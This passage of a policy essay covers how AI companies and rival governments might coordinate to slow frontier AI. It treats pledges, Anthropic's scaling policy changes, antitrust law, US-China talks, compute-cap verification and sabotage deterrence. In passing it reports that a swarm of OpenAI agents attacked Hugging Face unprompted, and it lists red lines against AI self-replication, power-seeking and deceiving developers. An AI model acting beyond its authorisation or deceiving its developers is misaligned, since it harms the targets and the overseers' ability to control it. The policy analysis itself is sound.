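5. **Does the request fit the threat and leave the rival a way to reciprocate?** A risk of cyberattacks is a reason to repair software, but not necessarily to build AGI sooner. The speaker should also say what the rival could do to make the response unnecessary. Lawfare makes a related point about proportion, arguing that the modest benefits of leading in AI don't justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to other technologies.

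Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt is a fairly good example of how to warn about a rival without feeding a race. It cited specific signs of German interest that others could investigate, namely the halt in uranium sales and the research in Berlin. It said only that atomic bombs might be possible, though perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and didn't claim that Germany was building one or was ahead. Its requests were small enough to make sense even if the danger turned out to be remote. It named Szilard, whose research stood to benefit, but didn't disclose that he had helped write it. It offered Germany nothing to reciprocate, though it is hard to see what Einstein could have offered Hitler, and a private letter was at least unlikely to provoke him.

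Even so, Einstein's letter helped start a project that outlasted the German threat. He could not have prevented this with better wording, but someone who warns about a rival can ask the government to review the evidence on a fixed date and stop the project if the threat has gone.

Amodei's warning about China in his September 2026 essay does much worse. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". He thought that even if they avoided those risks, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. He was, however, arguing for American companies to slow down, though only by as much as they lead China.

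The passage gives no evidence that a lead in AI would be enough for military domination. Bauschard agrees that China is a serious rival, but points out that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and organised armed forces. Amodei says what "will" happen without giving a probability, and infers a danger to the whole world from what China could do, without discussing what the Chinese government wants. It is well known that he runs an AI company, but his comparison still flatters American developers, none of whom can reliably align a superintelligence. In the essay, Amodei also called for tighter chip controls, and the Global Times treated the essay as a plan to hold China back.

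Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming it will obey Beijing. That is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions the alignment risks of Chinese projects first.

A better version might read:

> Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and one of them, Zhipu, says it has matched our Mythos model. Independent experts should test that claim. I know of no public evidence that China's government has an AGI programme or plans to attack us with AI. But if its armed forces could break into our military networks before we repaired them, even a lead of a few months could let them do great damage. I think there is about a 10% chance of this in the next two years, and I would lower that estimate if Zhipu's model did badly in tests. My company competes with Zhipu, so others should check what I say. The government should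 pay for urgent repairs to our networks and review the threat in six months. Nobody in either country knows how to control a superintelligence. American companies should slow down, and we could slow down further if Chinese companies let outsiders confirm that they had slowed down too.

The 10% is a placeholder, since only Amodei could say what he believes. This version leaves out chip controls. Someone who thinks they are necessary could add them, along with conditions for ending them.

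The new version is longer and less exciting, which is a disadvantage in Washington, where mentioning China helps get proposals approved. A politician might quote only the sentence about military networks. But that sentence would at least lead to a discussion about repairing the networks, and repairing them would make the country safer even if Zhipu had exaggerated.

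## How can companies and alignment researchers coordinate without speeding up AI?

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. Since 2018, AI companies have tried several ways around this problem, from promising to help a rival to proposing a speed limit for the whole industry.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. If the promise worked, two leading companies would stop racing when racing was most dangerous.

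The promise had several weaknesses. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough, and founders of AI companies tend to think they are more careful than everyone else. It would have to estimate the chances of success of a project whose best results might be secret. No outsider could enforce the promise. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have enough influence, which gave it a reason to keep racing until the promise's conditions were met.

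OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one of the company's protections against a late race. But OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and he proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Wide sharing might stop one company from dominating the others, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to slow down.

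### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if others do the same or if a stated event occurs. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists what Anthropic thinks this would require. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

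A small example shows why the number of signatures matters. Suppose there are five equal companies. Each one that slows down makes AI safer, which is worth 1 to every company, including itself, but it loses business worth 3. A company that slows down alone ends up 2 worse off, so none of them does. If all five slow down, each is 2 better off. Now suppose they can sign a pledge that takes effect only when a set number of them have signed:

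| Signatures needed | Result for each signer if exactly that many sign | Result for each company that stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | Nobody stays out |

A company can safely sign early if the pledge binds nobody until at least four of the five companies have signed. But if four signatures are enough, each company would prefer to be the one that stays out, since it would enjoy the extra safety and keep its customers. Requiring all five signatures removes this temptation, because any refusal cancels the pledge, but it also gives the most reckless company a veto.

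Fear of rivals makes such a pledge harder to design. If the companies come to believe that they would lose 4.5 by slowing down, perhaps because a competitor could gain a lasting lead, four signatures are no longer enough to make the pledge worthwhile. If they expect to lose more than 5, even a unanimous pledge fails.

Signers could also cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that secretly breaks the pledge saves 3 and loses 1 in safety, so it gains 2. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed 4 to deter it. A real pledge would also need enough signers and a good chance of catching cheats.

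A pledge can also depend on what an AI system does. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause similar work once notified. They resume when the danger has been investigated and made manageable. But a company that expects a failed test to stop its work has a reason to test less thoroughly.

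### How Anthropic's promise wore down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

The exceptions to Anthropic's safety rules grew over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause.

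Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives as the reason a collective action problem, in which each company acting in its own interest can leave all of them worse off. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

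Anthropic also had reasons besides its rivals to revise the policy. Under the old version, admitting that a model had become dangerous could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also thought the highest standards of security against theft were not yet achievable.

But in the new policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do, much as a hunter in the Stag Hunt leaves his post because he doubts the others will stay at theirs. This is probably the clearest case of fear of rivals weakening a safety commitment at a leading AI company.

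Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to try to match any competitor's safeguard that worked better at a similar cost. It also listed stricter rules it would follow if it was confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

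Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards and let the company relax them if rivals were careless. Its new policy starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If every company followed the old policy, all of them would start out strict and none would have a reason to relax, whereas under the new one they could all wait for someone else to add safeguards first.

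The change also made some people trust Anthropic less. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment in almost every conversation the commenter had with them about it. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. That seems right, although an actual pause would have been strong evidence that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed the government to act.

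### From a letter to an accord

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

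Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and suggests that the regulatory environment may be the reason. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of one of its own. The government could therefore hold up a release, but this did not necessarily slow research. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry increasingly agreed that it might need to slow down, but no company could risk doing so alone.

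On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside experts ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
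3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The pacing he proposed would not stop all training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

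*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Only Altman's promise committed a competitor to anything specific. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition and profit as obstacles, in addition to Trump's opposition. It also reports that OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. The postponement might have relieved some commercial pressure, but it was not a pause in research.

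On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks mainly its reputation.

### What had happened by December?

By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. But the companies had made more proposals. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new step. The same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a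 speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Anthropic had also acted on its own, delaying the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time. Dozens of capabilities engineers moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Six weeks is short, but the delay was a real sacrifice for a company that had joined the stock market on 19 November.

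La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company was therefore willing to wait at least 46 days longer if everyone else had to. Part of the gap may reflect caution about an untested rule, but it looks much like the collective action problem that Anthropic described in February. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

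### Can outsiders see enough?

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that some governments place inside banks. These evaluators can see how a company trains a model as well as how the finished model behaves. They could confirm that a company has slowed down, which a competitor needs to know before it slows down too.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says that they have not given them the full access of an employee. Even an honest company has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who see only part of the work can miss a hidden project, and those who see everything could carry ideas from one company to another and speed up both. Companies could reduce this second risk by letting evaluators inspect secrets on site and publish only their conclusions about safety.

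Evaluators may also lack independence from the companies they evaluate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also reports that METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from a foundation that Karnofsky co-founded. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This doesn't show that an evaluator has hidden anything, but one that depends on a company for money may hesitate to embarrass it. It would be safer for every developer to pay into a common fund and let a public body choose the evaluators.

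Incident reports can spread a warning without revealing everything about a model. When one company reports an escape or an attack, others can look for the same fault before it causes harm. Amodei wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents publicly. The main weakness is that companies can't report incidents they don't notice and may prefer not to report embarrassing ones. If only honest companies report, they will look the most dangerous. A legal duty to report would help, as would lighter penalties for companies that report promptly.

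Reports should describe what went wrong without revealing how capable the model is, since news of a strong rival can lead other developers to skimp on safety. For example, an evaluator could pass on an urgent warning without naming the company or giving the model's test scores.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop this method to train models on goals that are hard to write down. It also made ChatGPT much more useful, and ChatGPT led Google to hurry its own AI work. Companies would probably have developed a similar method eventually, because it would have improved their products.

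This spillover can happen in several ways. A tool that shows why a model makes mistakes also helps developers correct them. An AI that follows instructions more reliably can do more of the work of building its successor. Safety can also become a reason to build stronger models. OpenAI says its best safety work has come from its most capable models, and Amodei thinks Anthropic can influence its competitors more when it leads them, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

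Suppose a finding saves alignment researchers six months of work. Publishing it would gain them a net four months if it brought AGI forward by two months, but lose them two if it brought AGI forward by eight. Researchers can't measure these effects exactly, but they can consider which is likely to be larger. If competitors are about to find the same thing, keeping it secret would delay AGI very little.

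OpenAI uses a different test and says the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. But this ratio can increase even while safety falls behind faster. If yearly safety progress rose from 2 units to 3 while capability progress rose from 10 to 14, the ratio would improve, but capabilities would pull ahead of safety by 11 units a year instead of 8.

The following rules extend the earlier advice on publishing to what companies share with each other:

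| Who should get it | What to share | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | Evidence that a safeguard failed, general methods for detecting dangerous behaviour, and records of whether a company kept its promises | Other developers can avoid the same mistakes, and outsiders can check the claims |
| Evaluators and other companies' safety staff | Working attacks on safeguards, flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and the exact questions in a test for dangerous capabilities | Publication could help attackers, or let developers train a model to pass the test |
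| Nobody outside the company, except evaluators who need it | Methods that mainly make models more capable, the files that make up a trained model, and plans for prices or launch dates | Rivals could use the methods to go faster, and exchanging business plans could break competition law |

When in doubt, researchers should share a finding with the smaller audience first, because they can publish it later but can't make it secret again once it's public. A company could abuse this rule to hide embarrassing results, so someone outside the company should be able to challenge its decision to limit sharing.

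Companies can also encourage each other to be careful without exchanging research. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but this is a plausible way to spread a precaution without spreading a training method.

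### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Competition law may be the most immediate obstacle to a pledge among companies. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A promise by several companies to stop developing or releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

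Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. Felstead describes a Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the idea that competition itself could be too dangerous. It might treat AI differently, since a disaster would affect people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

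How much risk a company takes depends on the kind of pause:

| Kind of pause | Legal risk | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Weak, because others can carry on |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate | Stronger, if enough companies join |
| Companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Potentially strong, if they can check compliance |

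A pledge that works is therefore stronger evidence against its signers, because its clauses on notification, inspection and penalties help to prove that an agreement exists. The five-company pledge above would have this problem.

The most reliable solution would be a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at the same danger threshold, since complying with a law is not an antitrust conspiracy. A more modest proposal, published in Lawfare, is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state in guidance that they will weigh the benefits of honest safety work. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. In November, lawyers were still advising AI companies on the antitrust risks of safety agreements (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

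Some critics think the companies are using safety as an excuse to escape competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. It could, for example, let companies discuss a dangerous capability when an official is present, but forbid them to discuss prices, customers or launch dates. Even without an exemption, competition law does not stop a company from delaying its own model, inviting evaluators or publishing an incident report.

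### Free riders and newcomers

A company that refuses to slow down can take customers from companies that slow down. This is the strongest argument for a law, because voluntary pledges attract the companies that need them least. Amodei also argues that only regulation can reach companies unwilling to cooperate.

Free riders may also gain less than they expect. A company that catches up by copying the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down. This doesn't apply to companies already at the frontier, so they are the most important ones to include in the pledge.

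Sacks alleges regulatory capture because he thinks large companies can afford the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but the makers of many small, specialised models can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and argues that its chief executive should not set the pace. A leading company would benefit from any rule that froze the current ranking.

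Amodei's proposal partly addresses the concern that rules could protect the leading companies, because it would apply only to frontier companies. His speed limit would also mainly restrict the leaders, since a developer that is catching up could keep improving while the leader waits. Mandatory audits are more likely to protect the leaders, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Governments could charge fees in proportion to revenue and let a body without ties to the leading companies set the thresholds.

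Exempting small companies could also exempt dangerous models. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A threshold based on what a model can do would address this risk better than one based on company size. Newcomers would then be exempt unless their models were dangerous, in which case they would have to meet the same standard as Anthropic.

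## What can rival governments agree on while they distrust each other?

A US law can bind every frontier developer in the United States, but not those in China. Binding developers in both countries would take an agreement between the two governments, and each would worry that the other might cheat. How much damage cheating could do depends on the agreement. A government loses very little if its rival lies over a hotline, but it could lose a great deal if it stops training its best models while its rival secretly continues.

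Let *g* be what a country gains if both sides keep an agreement, *h* the harm it suffers if its rival cheats unnoticed, and *d* the chance of catching a cheat in time to prevent that harm. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, signing makes sense when *pg* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*h*, which simplifies to

*p* > (1 − *d*)*h* / (*g* + (1 − *d*)*h*).

With invented numbers, a hotline with a gain of 1 and a possible harm of 0.1 is worth having even if the rival is only 10% likely to use it honestly. A limit on training with a gain of 10 and a possible harm of 40 requires an 80% chance that the rival will comply if nobody can detect cheating. Good inspection can make up for a lot of missing trust, since a 29% chance is enough if inspectors would catch nine cheats out of ten.

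Here are the main options, roughly in order of how much trust they need:

| Agreement | What a country risks if its rival cheats |
| --- | --- |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Believing a false explanation |
| Shared safety findings | Giving away more than it receives |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Little that it didn't risk already |
| Shared list of dangerous capabilities | Giving up something that its rival secretly builds |
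| Caps on large training runs | Falling behind, perhaps permanently |
| Joint international project | Losing its secrets, or the finished AI, to its partner |

By late 2026, the United States and China had started on the first three.

### A channel with two names

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from both countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks, but little came of it.

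Days after the trade talks, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

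Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said he and Xi had agreed on the term. Most researchers use it much more narrowly, so a government that wanted to escape a promise about "super intelligence" could claim that the promise covered only machines that don't exist yet.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents strengthened the case for a hotline between Washington and Beijing. If such agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would do this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous.

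A hotline also needs rules. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, adds in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should settle how quickly to report an incident, what to share and what happens to a country that fails to report. Even good rules don't guarantee that the other side will answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

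Sharing safety findings requires a little more trust. Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two countries to exchange good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Each country would benefit if the other's models stayed under control. American officials encouraged the Soviets to put coded locks on their nuclear weapons during the Cold War for a similar reason. But some AI safety methods also make models more powerful, which the locks did not do for the weapons, so tests and descriptions of failures are a better place to start than training methods.

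### Humans in command

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but he later spoke more narrowly of "major" military operations.

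This agreement is hard to assess because no written statement after the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

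The nuclear promise is narrower and clearer. No government would let foreign inspectors read the software in its nuclear command system, but the promise requires little trust because a country that lets a faulty program launch its missiles also endangers itself. Rendall and colleagues still doubt that every nuclear power would keep it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and a weaker country that feared a surprise attack might want something similar.

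A human can also be in charge in name only. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He wants governments to work out in advance how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether their officials held the separate dialogue. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, an essay by Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. There seems to be no public account of what happened on the 27th. The clearest known result of the November diplomacy is the spoken agreement on military AI. The governments had published no rules for the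 incident channel.

The rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) calls the restrictions a test of the countries' fragile détente. Bessent told reporters that American companies had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that this competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

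Trump's position was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. But in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident America was ahead. If Chan is right, a president who feared that China was about to win might have refused to talk. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

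### Which capabilities are too dangerous?

Two countries have to agree on what dangerous AI is before they can ban it. 玉渊谭天 put this first on its list for November, asking what counts as a major risk and which behaviours show that a model is seriously out of control. Abiri suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Western and Chinese scientists have already jointly proposed several red lines for AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao said no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power in unauthorised ways, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about these abilities.

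Rival governments could probably agree most easily to prevent dangers that neither wants, such as AI that helps terrorists make a virus. Agreeing on cyberattacks is harder because both countries' armed forces want to be good at them, and Beijing's reaction to Mythos showed how much it wants to keep up. A ban on AI cyberattack abilities would therefore need far more trust than a ban on AI that helps terrorists, and inspectors would have to test companies' unreleased models.

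### What could inspectors check?

A cap on training runs limits the computing power a developer may use to train a model. It is easier to check than a ban on a particular model ability, because training the most powerful models still takes thousands of specialised chips.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip factories and sales records | How many new AI chips a country could have | Old, smuggled or rented chips |
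| Satellite images | Large data centres and their power lines | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Electricity use | Roughly how hard a site is working | Whether it is training a model or doing similar work |
| Inspectors and records from the chips | Whether a known site kept to the limit | Secret sites and research ideas |

Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory. Chips that countries already own would be harder to count. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries.

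Inspectors who find a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, proposes a method. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the recorded run could have produced them. They would need chips that nobody could tamper with and a way to inspect the work without stealing it.

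A large training run would be hard to hide because of the chips and electricity it needs. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). To finish a run of that size in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips and 45 megawatts of electricity, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A run a hundredth as large would need only about 320 chips and half a megawatt, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

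Better algorithms make this problem worse over time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range: five to 14 months). At the eight-month rate, a developer that stays under a fixed cap could get eight times as much out of its computing power after two years. After about four and a half years, 320 chips could do what once took 32,000.

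Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and checking it would become harder each time. The cap might slow this process, since researchers need large computers to test many of their ideas. But developers can also improve a model by letting it think for longer when people use it, which a cap on training wouldn't limit. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. Each side would then have to trust that AI.

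### The Baruch Plan and its successors

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Baruch Plan, as it became known, drew on a report by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would not work, because a country could use the same plant for electricity or bombs. The plan therefore called for an international authority to own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants.

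Baruch added that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls began to work. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because it needed Soviet support.

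Each side had asked the other to take the first big risk. The Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and the Americans would have had to give up their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building their own, which they were. Better timing might not have saved the plan, since Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. But if both sides had taken smaller steps at the same time, it would at least have been clearer whether he was willing to cooperate.

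Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

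- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations are legal, but inspectors monitor them.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility.
- Research that brings superintelligence closer, or makes the treaty harder to verify, is illegal.

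The low limit on chips makes sense if cheating is a serious worry. A secret cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. After two more years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, it could get the same result in about seven months, so the treaty has to restrict research as well as chips. That restriction is probably its weakest part, because research ideas are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also require governments to give up far more than they have seemed willing to.

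In *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a plan that governments could accept more easily. They would agree in advance on what would show that AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly. When those signs appeared, developers would pause briefly while countries met to write treaties for what came next.

MacAskill's plan requires much less at the start. A short pause also gives a cheat less time to gain a lead, so it requires less trust. But governments would face the hardest bargaining when the leading country had the most to gain by going ahead, and they might disagree about whether the agreed moment had arrived. The treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this delay, but requires large sacrifices before most officials are convinced of the danger. Governments could combine the two plans by building the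 inspection system now and agreeing later on how strict the limits should be.

A joint international project to build AGI would be closer to the authority in the Baruch Plan. If every major country joined and built nothing outside it, there would be no rival to fear. But a finished model would be easier to take than a uranium mine, because a spy could leave with a copy. The members would also have to decide who gives the AI its orders. A joint project therefore needs more trust than the other options, even though it would do the most to end the race.

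### Could threats of sabotage replace an agreement?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on promises. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could first spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally attack its data centres or power plants. If every country expected this response, none would have much reason to attempt such a project.

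Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are already vulnerable to such attacks. To keep a small clash from growing, they want countries to make clear in advance what they would attack and why, to build data centres far from cities, and to be more open about their projects.

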